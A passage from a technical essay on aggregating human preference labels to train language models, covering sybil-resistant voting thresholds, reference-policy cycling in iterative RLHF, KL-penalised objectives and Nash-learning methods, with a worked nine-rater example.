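σ + ½(1 − σ) = ½ + σ/2

In the worst case for liveness, every sybil votes against a change. The genuine voters make up a share of 1 − σ, which exceeds the threshold only if σ is below one-third. Otherwise, the sybils can block any change, even one that every genuine voter wants. The protection hinders change less when there are fewer sybils. If sybils make up 10 percent of voters and all oppose a change, it needs about 61 percent of the genuine votes to pass.

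If two of a panel's nine raters are sybils (fake raters), the rule requires six votes, so that at least four come from the seven genuine raters. The six-vote threshold that stopped the cycle at A would therefore also protect the panel against two sybils. With three sybils, safety requires seven votes, so the six genuine raters can no longer change the default by themselves.

With several candidates, Shahaf and colleagues apply the higher threshold both to the screening and to the comparisons among the survivors. They prove safety for a rule that keeps the status quo, r, if no survivor beats all the others. A fallback based on margins would weaken this guarantee, because sybils could stop the genuine raters' favourite from clearly beating a rival and then increase that rival's margin over r. Most genuine raters would still prefer the rival to r, but they might have chosen something else without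 the sybils.

All this requires an estimate of σ, which Shahaf and colleagues propose to obtain by checking a random sample of voters. It also assumes that every genuine voter votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, drop that assumption. Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo and then takes a simple majority. Let μ be the share of the whole population, sybils included, that consists of genuine people who don't vote. If the abstainers could hold any opinions, the rule can be both safe and live only when

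3σ + 2μ < 1

and no other rule does better. Even without sybils, the guarantee disappears once half the people abstain. If those who vote are a random sample of the genuine population, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. This is the same as saying that sybils make up less than a third of those who actually vote.

The difference matters for AI labelling because nearly everyone who will use a model is an abstainer in this sense. A developer who takes whoever signs up has no such guarantee. A random sample recovers the one-third limit, but Meir and colleagues show that safety then holds only with high probability. The risk of failure shrinks as the number of genuine raters grows, so it is higher with a group as small as nine.

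### Moving the reference policy

The model being trained is a policy, meaning that it gives each possible response some probability. A penalty keeps it close to a reference policy, which some developers reset to the latest model after each round. Resetting it resembles making each winner the new default, except that the probabilities can shift gradually instead of jumping from one response to another.

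Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens after many rounds. In their model, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

(reference probability of y) × e^(β × win rate of y)

where β sets the size of the update. The win rate is measured against a mixture of responses, of which a share λ comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. A further number, α, says how far the reference follows the model. At α = 0 the reference never moves, and at α = 1 the developer resets it completely each round.

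If all opponents come from the current model and β is very large, the new model almost always gives the best reply to its predecessor. In the nine-rater example, the best reply to r is B, the best reply to B is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B again, as in the voting.

Smaller updates do not necessarily help. For a balanced cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the probabilities keep oscillating around an even mixture if

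α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With a complete reset, α is 1, so the condition holds for any update that uses some of the model's own responses. The model settles only if it starts exactly at the even mixture, but it can drift away slowly. For the balanced panel with 6–3 majorities, a is 1/6. Near the even mixture, each round multiplies the distance from it by about 1.005 if β is 1, and by about 1.11 if β is 5. When β is 1, the distance takes around 150 rounds to double, so a developer who runs three or four rounds would see no sign of a problem.

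Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point and for any preferences:

α + (βλ/2) × M < 1

Here M measures how far the win rates are from one-half, and is the largest singular value of the matrix of win rates after subtracting one-half from each entry. For A, B and C in the nine-rater example, M is about 0.33. If all opponents come from the current model and α is 0.9, the condition requires β to be below about 0.6, but with a fixed reference β can be as high as 6. Neither result applies in the range between the two conditions. The practical advice is to make smaller updates, mix in responses from a fixed source, and keep some weight on the original reference.

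If the responses have a clear order instead of a cycle, with stronger preferences between those further apart, completely resetting the reference after each round eventually puts all the probability on the best response. A voting rule would choose that response too, but a developer may have wanted the model to keep some variety.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on HelpSteer, a dataset of scored responses. They built preferences among four responses to a prompt by picking a scoring criterion at random for each pair, which gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, the oscillations grew on average as α or β × λ increased. The simulations confirm that the effect doesn't need a perfectly balanced cycle. They provide less evidence about real panels, because the cycles came from switching criteria between pairs and the researchers trained no language models.

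### Resetting without going in circles

Resetting the reference each round is safe if the developer changes what the model competes against. In the unstable version, each new model learns to beat its predecessor's responses. In a proximal point method, each new model instead learns to compete against its own new responses while staying close to its predecessor, which means solving a small game before each reset. Near the even mixture of a balanced cycle, the unstable update multiplies the model's distance from that mixture by a factor greater than one. Solving the game exactly divides the distance by the same factor, so the model spirals inwards. It converges to a Nash equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

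Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, combine this idea with a fixed reference. Their method has two anchors, the original model and one that follows the model in training. They first analyse plain self-play, in which a model trains against its own current responses and only the fixed reference restrains it. Their proof that self-play converges requires a strong enough penalty for leaving the reference, and they don't know whether convergence itself requires this. With the second anchor, they can prove convergence without that requirement.

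Tying the model less tightly to the second anchor lets each round make more progress but makes the small game harder to solve. The practical version, Nash Prox, avoids separate rounds by making the second anchor a running average of the model's parameters. In a test with Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, an AI judge preferred Nash Prox to the version without the second anchor in 56 percent of comparisons. This is a modest but clear gain, though it doesn't show that cycles were limiting the other version.

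*GARIP* (2026) also uses a running average, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The running average performs as well as replacing the reference with a fresh snapshot at intervals when both methods use their best settings. It is safer at its usual settings, because the snapshot method can fail unless someone knows to shorten the interval. The advantage appears only in games where plain self-play cycles, so a developer whose labels rarely form cycles might gain nothing from it.

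Some guarantees apply to the average of the models from every round, which can converge even while the latest model keeps circling. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that using this average would require storing and running every past model, which is impractical for large models, so it aims to make the last model converge. However, in experiments on artificial preferences, Tiapkin and colleagues found that EGPO's two-step updates were not enough to stabilise a neural network.

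*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) examines a method with this gap, Direct Nash Optimization, which resets the reference to the current model each round. In theory, the average of its models converges, and each exact update produces a model that beats the one before. The practical version approximates these updates and keeps a single model, so neither guarantee applies to it. Even if each model did beat the one before, the updates could still go from B to A to C and back to B, since A beats B, C beats A and B beats C.

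Three rounds raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. This is a large improvement, although GPT-4o also supplied the model answers and judged the results. The result doesn't show whether successive models would eventually cycle, because there were only three rounds and every comparison was with an outside opponent. A developer could check for a cycle by keeping every version and comparing each new model with all the earlier ones.

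## Turning the rule into a training objective

In the examples so far, a developer chooses among a few responses that raters have compared. A trained model also has to answer prompts that no rater has seen, so the developer needs a way to turn votes into a general change in behaviour. The simplest way is to apply the voting rule to each prompt in a training set and fine-tune the model on the winners. The more common way is to use the same labels to give every response a score, then train the model to produce responses that score well.

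### Collecting labels against a default

For each prompt, the developer samples several candidates and one default response, r, and stores r so that every rater sees the same text. Several raters compare each candidate with r, in random order and without knowing which response is the default. The developer then screens the candidates and looks for a Condorcet winner as in any status-quo vote.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that usually only one person labels each comparison, because a second label would double the cost. In an OpenAI project that the paper cites, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons show a lot about one person's preferences but don't establish what a majority prefers.

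Establishing a majority for a single candidate can take hundreds of labels. Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true majority, and accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing one when opinion is evenly split. The standard calculation gives these numbers:

| Share of people who prefer the candidate to r | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 80% | 15 |

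Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated the figure of 617 labels for comparing whole models, but here it applies to every close candidate on every prompt. Sixteen such candidates would need 9,872 labels for one prompt. HelpSteer3, a dataset that Wang and colleagues used to train reward models, has about 40,500 labelled examples, and that many labels would settle only 65 close candidates. A panel of nine needs far fewer labels, but it often gets such a close majority wrong.

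### Predicting what raters would say

Developers avoid most of this labeling by training a model on labels from many prompts to predict the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a given response to r. One label per pair can be enough to make these predictions right on average. To check them, developers can take all the pairs for which the model predicts about 55 percent, collect new labels, and see whether raters prefer the response to r about 55 percent of the time. This takes hundreds of labels for each group of predictions rather than for each candidate.

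The Bradley–Terry formula could not fit the nine raters' cycle, but it can match the results exactly when every label compares a candidate with r, because those comparisons cannot form a cycle. The fitted scores put A 0.69, B 1.25 and C 0.22 above r, which ranks the candidates in the same order as their margins.

This works only if the developer keeps the individual labels, since majority verdicts would record only that A, B and C all beat r.

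Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues more generally for learning probabilities first and applying a cut-off afterwards. Training usually includes controls that discourage extreme predictions. If the training objective already contains the cut-off, these controls can pull responses on either side of it towards the same score, and no later step can separate them. Keeping the probabilities also lets a developer move from a simple majority to a two-thirds threshold without retraining the predictor. Gans's result depends on technical conditions about the value of information and concerns predictions in general, so it is a reason to try this order on preference labels but does not prove that it works better there.

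A learned predictor introduces its own errors. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) reports experiments in which learned predictors were 80 to 85 percent accurate, although their training labels came from a single AI judge and so contained none of the disagreement of a human panel.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes such errors worse, as it does with a small panel. Suppose only 45 percent of people prefer each of 16 candidates to r, and the prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. At least one candidate would then appear viable about 94 percent of the time. Training has a similar effect, because it steers the model towards responses that the predictor overrates. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses reward models that learn from comparisons between the trained policy's responses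 and a reference policy's, and tracks their overconfidence in the trained policy's response.

Developers who use an AI judge also need to distinguish its confidence from the share of people who agree with it. A judge may assign a 99 percent probability to B being slightly better than r, while only 55 percent of people prefer B. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities often move close to certainty when it reasons before giving its answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem during training, in which the judge's underlying scores gave nearly the maximum reward for little or no improvement.

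### One number for each response

Suppose a developer has a good predictor and trains the model to win as often as possible against r. Each response's score is then its win rate, the probability that a random rater prefers it to r. For the nine raters, the win rate is 7/9 for B, 6/9 for A and 5/9 for C. Scores can always be ranked, so the objective cannot contain a cycle, even though the majority preferences among A, B and C do.

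The order is the same as the order by margin, because with n raters and no ties, a response with win rate p has a margin of n(2p − 1). Maximising win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore the continuous version of choosing by margins alone. (Some methods train against an opponent that adapts, which brings the cycle back.)

Like choosing by margins alone, the objective does not look for a Condorcet winner. A set of preferences that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, constructed for another purpose provides a clear case. Each row gives the probability that the response on the left beats the one at the top:

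| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats all of them. If y₂ is the default, y₁ has a 99 percent win rate against it and y₄ has a 75 percent win rate. The fixed-opponent objective therefore favours y₁, although three-quarters of people prefer y₄ to y₁. The margin-over-status-quo rule would choose y₄.

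The opponent can also be a policy, which may respond differently each time. A candidate's win rate is then an average over the opponent's responses, and it can be high even if the candidate loses to one of them. Suppose the opponent gives one response 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A candidate that loses to the first 5–4 and beats the second 9–0 has an average win rate of 67 percent, even though it loses to the more common response. Storing a single default response for each prompt avoids this problem.

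Win rates have the advantage of being bounded. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains a model to beat a fixed correct answer to each prompt. Once a response is much better than that answer, further improvement barely changes its probability of winning, so training concentrates on prompts where the two are close in quality.

### Opponent policy and reference policy

The objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed is the usual source for this kind of training. It asks for the policy π that maximises

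average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the first term, y is a response from π, the policy in training, and y′ is a response from μ, the opponent policy. Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the first term is π's win rate against μ. The second term penalizes π for departing from the reference policy, π_ref, with weight τ.

A base model can serve as the opponent, the reference, or both. The opponent determines what counts as an improvement, and the reference determines which changes are heavily penalized. Zhang and Ranganath used a fine-tuned starting model for both in their training runs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the model from before preference training as an opponent only in evaluation, to measure how much the training helped.

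Standard RLHF needs no explicit opponent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry formula holds and Ψ is the logarithm of the odds, the first term equals the reward score of y minus the opponent's average score. The trained model cannot change that average, so the opponent has no effect on the solution. A developer who says that RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point is therefore describing a reference policy. The objective does not measure whether a majority prefers the new responses to the old ones.

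The log odds also cause trouble when a panel is unanimous. A 9–0 result has infinite log odds, so the best policy never gives the losing response, whatever the penalty. A response that 80 percent of people prefer has about a 13 percent chance of winning all nine votes, so a small panel can easily be unanimous by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward models do not fit such extreme labels exactly. Using the win rate instead avoids the problem because it never exceeds one.

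Results about one opponent do not automatically apply to another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies the simpler method of sampling several responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. It extends guarantees about win rates against the reference policy to other opponents, but the guarantees weaken by a factor that depends on how much the opponent's probabilities differ from the reference policy's.

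### The KL penalty and its solution

The KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another. For a single prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. If the reference policy is what the model does now, the penalty charges for distance from the status quo, much like the distance fallback that Shapiro and Talmon describe. The distance is between two sets of probabilities, though, and has nothing to do with votes. A reference that always gave the same response r would make every change infinitely expensive.

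The objective has an exact solution, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive for any Ψ. To see how it works, write f(y) for the win rate of y against the opponent. The policy then has to maximise

Σ π(y) f(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Dividing by τ and combining the two sums gives

−Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(f(y)/τ)) )

Now let Z be the total of π_ref(y) e^(f(y)/τ) over all responses, and define a new policy:

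π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(f(y)/τ) / Z

With this definition, the previous expression equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, the best policy is π*. It gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(win rate / τ), the formula that Chen and colleagues apply in each round.

For the nine raters, take r as the opponent and a reference policy that gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time. Since r counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, the win rates are 0.778 for B, 0.667 for A, 0.556 for C and 0.5 for r. The solution depends on the penalty weight:

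| Penalty weight τ | B | A | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

As the weight approaches zero, the model always gives the response with the largest margin over r. As the weight grows, the model returns to the reference policy and the votes have less and less effect. In between, it gives a mixture of responses. At a weight of 0.1, the mixture in the table wins 72.6 percent of comparisons with r and incurs a penalty of 0.046, for a score of 0.680. Always giving B would win more often, but its larger penalty would lower the score to 0.639. Staying at the reference would score 0.625.

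A small weight also magnifies small differences in the labels, as Halpern and colleagues warn. Changing one label out of nine shifts a win rate by 0.11. That shift multiplies a response's odds relative to r by about 3 at a weight of 0.1, and by about 260 at 0.02.

Some developers may find it easier to limit the total change than to choose a weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a solution of the same form, also with separate opponent and reference policies, in which a cap on the KL divergence determines the weight. In the nine-rater example, a cap of 0.46 gives the same policy as a weight of 0.1.

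### Why the penalty is no substitute for screening

The solution contains a hidden voting threshold. Comparing any response y with r gives

π*(y) / π*(r) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(r)) × e^((f(y) − ½)/τ)

so y becomes more common than r only if its win rate exceeds

½ + τ log(π_ref(r) / π_ref(y))

At a weight of 0.1, the threshold depends on the reference policy as follows:

| In the reference policy | Win rate y needs to become or stay more common than r |
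|---|---|
| r is 100 times as common as y | 96% |
| r is 10 times as common as y | 73% |
| r and y are equally common | 50% |
| y is 10 times as common as r | 27% |

Screening by majority uses a threshold of 50 percent in every case. The penalty requires rare responses to win by a much larger margin, but lets common ones stay ahead of r even if most people prefer r.

The high thresholds can keep r in place even when a majority prefers another response. Suppose the reference policy gives r 97 percent of the time and A, B and C 1 percent each. At a weight of 0.1, the trained model would still give r about 81 percent of the time, although all three candidates beat it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a similar case with five responses. The base model gives the response that users like most so rarely that rewarding it alone achieves little, so the paper recommends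 also rewarding good responses that the model already gives more often.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) describes the same problem in distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviour, so a distilled reference policy makes good but unusual responses hard to recover. The penalty for them is large, and the model rarely produces them for raters to see. In tests with the SmolLM2 family of small models, preference training worked better before distillation than after.

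The penalty also fails to protect a majority if the opponent is not the default. Suppose that four raters rank the responses A, B, r, C, three rank them B, r, C, A, and two rank them C, r, A, B. Only B is viable, and r beats A 5–4. The developer uses B as the opponent and r's policy only as the reference, which gives r 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each. A has the highest win rate, since it beats B 6–3. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model gives A about 78 percent of the time and r about 6 percent, even though the penalty pulls towards r and most raters prefer r to A.

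When one policy is both opponent and reference, the exact solution still offers a weaker guarantee, which is that it wins at least half its comparisons with that policy. The reference policy scores ½, because it wins half its comparisons with itself and incurs no penalty. The exact solution must score at least as much, and its penalty is never negative, so its win rate must be at least ½. This holds for each prompt, but only on average over the model's responses. The trained model could still sometimes give a response that most people consider worse than anything the reference policy produces.

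Restoring the screen requires a rule that excludes responses with win rates of ½ or less against the stored default. Under the same objective, the best policy that gives only viable responses keeps the formula above for those responses and sets every other response's probability to zero. For the nine raters, with a weight of 0.1 and a uniform reference, it gives B 70 percent of the time, A 23 percent and C 8 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). A trained language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so the developer would need either a large penalty for non-viable responses or a filter on the finished model's output. Both depend on the predictor being accurate near 50 percent, where its errors do the most damage.

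### What developers have tested

Zhang and Ranganath ran the fixed-opponent objective on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with an AI judge instead of human raters. For the plain win-rate version, they trained models in 24 settings, which combined two datasets, three ways of estimating preferences and four penalty weights. The trained models beat the starting model in 43 to 70 percent of comparisons.

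Two of the 24 results were below 50 percent, which the exact solution rules out. In one, training used the same judge that later evaluated the model, so errors in a learned predictor cannot be the cause. Zhang and Ranganath blame the difficulty of the optimisation. How well a run reduced its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of Ψ, penalty weight or predictor did. A developer should therefore compare the trained model with the default rather than rely on the formula.

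The tested method most similar to the margin score is the anchor method of Wang and colleagues, which counts how many of a fixed model's responses each new response beats. Taking the majority of eight verdicts from the AI judge on each pair raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.9 points, to 41.3 percent. These votes reduce the randomness of one judge, but they don't represent eight people with different preferences. The method also has no screening stage, so a response that beats two of eight anchors still gets a higher reward than one that beats none. The single-response baseline in the same study took its comparison response from the model in training, so the comparison changed as the model did, which may also help explain the baseline's lower score.

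The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a full-scale model with a similar objective. An AI judge compared each new response with an anchor response on nine attributes and returned one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour, which was converted to a reward between 0 and 1. This worked better than scoring responses one at a time, which squeezed the scores for each prompt into about a quarter of the available range. The developers also subtracted a penalty for length, because the judge preferred longer responses. Their automated evaluation predicted that the finished model would beat a rival, GLM 5.2, 56.5 percent of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3 percent of the time. This close agreement is encouraging, but an overall average doesn't show whether the judge can tell which individual responses a majority would prefer.

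No published training run appears to use the full rule, which uses a panel's votes for screening, checks for a Condorcet winner and has a fallback for cycles. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that imitate two other voting rules and test them on artificial data, but neither rule gives a default option a special role.

The full rule is harder to train on because a response's success depends on what else the developer happened to sample. Suppose the model gives A, B and C equally often, and the developer applies the margin-over-status-quo rule to whichever of them appear in the sample:

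| Samples per prompt | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins | Chance that C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

With two samples, the cycle never appears, and the three responses win equally often, so fine-tuning on the winners would leave the model unchanged. Only larger samples trigger the fallback often enough to favour B. The fixed-opponent objective favours B at any sample size, because a response's win rate against r doesn't depend on the other candidates.

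Fine-tuning on winners has another limitation if the developer keeps the preferred response from every pair. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the resulting model beats the original with probability

½ + 2 × (variance of the original responses' average win rates)

where each average is against the original model. If that model gives A, B, C and r equally often, the nine raters would prefer the new model's responses only 51.6 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on B alone would raise this to 59.7 percent. The stricter selection that a voting rule provides could therefore be useful even on prompts without a cycle.

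Researchers could test the rule directly by training three copies of a model from the same starting point. One would be trained on win rate against a stored default, another on win rate with the screening added, and the third on the full rule with at least 16 samples per prompt. A new panel would then compare each model's responses with the default on prompts outside the training set. The most relevant result would be the share of prompts on which a majority prefers the default, since an average win rate can rise while that share stays the same.

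## Comparison with rules that have no default option

Training against a stored default requires someone to choose that default, r. Many other rules resolve a cycle using only the comparisons among the options. If r is one of the options, these rules treat it like any other response.

### Reward training as a Borda count

Standard reward training, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to the labels, has no default option. Xiao and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that this training orders responses by their Borda counts, provided that raters compare every pair equally often. A response's Borda count is the number of times raters rank it above another response. When the scores fit the labels as well as possible, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most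 wins gets the highest score.

| Points from the nine raters | B | A | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With r on the list | 17 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Without r | 10 | 10 | 7 | – |

With the default, r, on the list, B gets seven extra points and A gets six, so B wins by one point. B's fitted score is then about 0.12 above A's, which implies that 53 percent of raters prefer B to A, although only three of the nine do. Without r, A and B tie, so the default affects standard training too.

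The Borda count can miss a Condorcet winner, even one that most raters rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three prefer blue to red to green, and two prefer red to green to blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, but blue would win if green were withdrawn.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer asks about. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that leaving one pair out of a cycle changes the winner. With only A, B and C, A wins if nobody compares C with A, B wins if nobody compares A with B, and C wins if nobody compares B with C. Smaller imbalances also matter, because each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears. If all four responses are on the list but C appears half as often as the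 others, A overtakes B. If r is the opponent in nearly every comparison, the responses are ranked by their margins over r. Choosing by margins alone is therefore an extreme form of the Borda count, with r as the only rival.

Xiao and colleagues show that reward training does find a Condorcet winner when every pair has exactly one label. A response's points then equal the number of pairs it wins, so a Condorcet winner, which wins all of its pairs, has the most points. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for a second label. But the theorem is about a winner in the labels, which may not be the panel's choice. If a randomly chosen member of the nine-rater panel labels each of the six pairs, the labels contain a Condorcet winner about half the time, although the panel has none. A and B are each the Condorcet winner in about 20 percent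 of all labelings, C in 7 percent and r in 3 percent.

One recommendation for data with several labels per pair is to train on the majority's preference for each pair. Training then ranks responses by the number of majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule, and puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. It still leaves A, B and C, the responses in the cycle, tied.

### The smallest worst defeat

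Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. A loses only to C, by 1. B loses to A by 3, while C and r both lose to B by 5. Minimax therefore picks A and overrules the five raters who prefer C to A, the smallest majority in the cycle.

Minimax gives a definite answer without a default, and it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, since such an option has no defeats. But it can pick an option that loses to all the others. Suppose nine raters split into three equal groups that rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Four of the nine put r first and the other five put it last. Each candidate loses to one other candidate 6–3, but r loses to each of them only 5–4, so minimax picks r. The conservative rule would also keep r, but the margin-over-status-quo rule would replace it.

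### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. With these probabilities, no option beats a random draw from the lottery on average. For the nine raters, the probabilities are 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C. The table shows the check, which weights each option's margin against each opponent by that opponent's probability.

| Option | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Average margin over the lottery |
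|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 | (0 + 3 − 3)/9 = 0 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +5 | (−15 + 0 + 15)/9 = 0 |
| C | +1 | −5 | 0 | (5 − 5 + 0)/9 = 0 |
| r | −3 | −5 | −1 | (−15 − 5 − 3)/9 = −2.6 |

A, B and C each tie with the lottery, and r loses to it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery assigns it probability 1.

In a cycle of three, maximal lotteries give each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the smallest probability because C and A are nearly level, even though B has the largest margin over r and wins the Borda count. An option can also gain probability by losing support. If one of the four raters who rank the responses A, B, r, C moves B above A, A's lead over B narrows to 5–4, but A's probability rises from 5/9 to 5/7. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity, the condition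 that moving an option up in someone's ranking should never reduce its probability.

The lottery handles near-copies better than the margin rule does. It gives zero probability to the copy of B with a typing error, which B beats 9–0, and to the corrected copy of r, which loses to all three candidates. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions. A fixed default and randomness are both ways around Arrow's theorem, but randomness doesn't need a particular rater to break ties.

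### Training against an opponent that adapts

A developer cannot list every response a model might give, so applying a maximal lottery requires a training method. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against whichever opponent policy would do best against it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

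In practice, both policies also pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* derives the solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to

(reference probability of y) × e^(win rate of y against the policy itself / τ)

This is the formula for training against a fixed opponent, except that the trained policy has taken the opponent's place. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the four responses equally often, the two methods give quite different results for the nine raters:

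| Training method | A | B | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent r | 22% | 67% | 7% | 4% |
| Nash learning | 48% | 27% | 19% | 6% |
| Nash learning, penalty close to 0 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0% |

With the penalty, the Nash policy is guaranteed to win at least half its comparisons only against opponents that are no further from the reference. The penalty also gives r some probability, although all three candidates beat it. Without the penalty, only options in the top cycle get any probability. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies versions of Nash learning that first transform the win rates, and finds the exact condition under which they keep this property.

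*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's main drawback as a harder optimisation problem, in which each policy's best move depends on the other's. It also cites an early result in which a Nash-trained model beat an RLHF-trained one in 59.8 percent of comparisons on text summarisation.

### What a fixed opponent misses

The experiments in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* show how a fixed opponent can misjudge two models. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with six methods and tested the two best versions from each. A second Gemma model, trained on preference data, acted as the judge. Two of the methods were Nash-MD and magnetic preference optimisation (MPO):

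| Comparison | Win rates across versions |
|---|---|
| Nash-MD against the reference policy | 72.8–72.9% |
| MPO against the reference policy | 70.2–71.9% |
| MPO against Nash-MD | 50.8–53.6% |

A developer who looked only at win rates against the reference policy would prefer Nash-MD to MPO, yet MPO won all four direct comparisons between them. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The paper calls the judge's preferences non-transitive, but the six methods don't form a cycle. EGPO beat all the others head to head and had the highest win rate against the reference policy, at 76.9 to 77.4 percent. Ranking by win rate against the reference policy therefore put the best method first but got the order wrong further down. This resembles what Xu and colleagues found when they ranked models against different baselines.

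Two studies from 2026 report large gains from Nash methods, though neither shows that cycles were the reason. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model unchanged. For each prompt, their Best-of-Nash method samples up to 64 responses, has a preference model compare every pair, and draws the final response from the resulting lottery. An AI judge compared the outputs with reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets:

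| Dataset | One ordinary response | Best-of-Nash with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, this method roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned on preference data. But these gains combine the benefit of choosing from 64 responses with the benefit of choosing by lottery. The test measures win rate against a fixed answer, which a Nash method is not designed to maximise. The method also needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each response with a default would take 64.

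Errors in the preference model also do more damage to Nash methods than to methods that rely on reward scores. If the base model gives K responses equally often, the worst-case loss from such errors grows in proportion to K for Nash methods, but to the square root of K for the best reward-based methods. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a base model that rarely produces good responses is a bigger problem for Nash methods.

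The other study is by Tsai and colleagues, who tested Direct Nash Optimization. Besides the gains on Llama 3.1 8B, they raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 6.8 to 18.4 percent. However, in the practical version of the method, an AI judge rates every response numerically, and ratings for one prompt cannot form a cycle. Much of the benefit came from other parts of the procedure. In separate runs, removing the stronger model's answers from the candidates and no longer reusing pairs from earlier rounds each lowered scores by 6 to 10 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

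### A leader and a follower

The lottery's guarantee holds only against an opponent who doesn't know which response will be drawn. In a cycle, an opponent who sees the response first can always do better by answering A with C, B with A, and C with B. This opponent would win an average of 64 percent of comparisons against the nine-rater lottery.

Stackelberg learning trains a model for that situation. A Leader policy gives a response, and a Follower policy sees it and tries to give one that people like better. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, so without a penalty it can settle on the response that is hardest to beat. For the nine raters, that response is A, the minimax choice, because the Follower's reply, C, beats it only 56 percent of the time.

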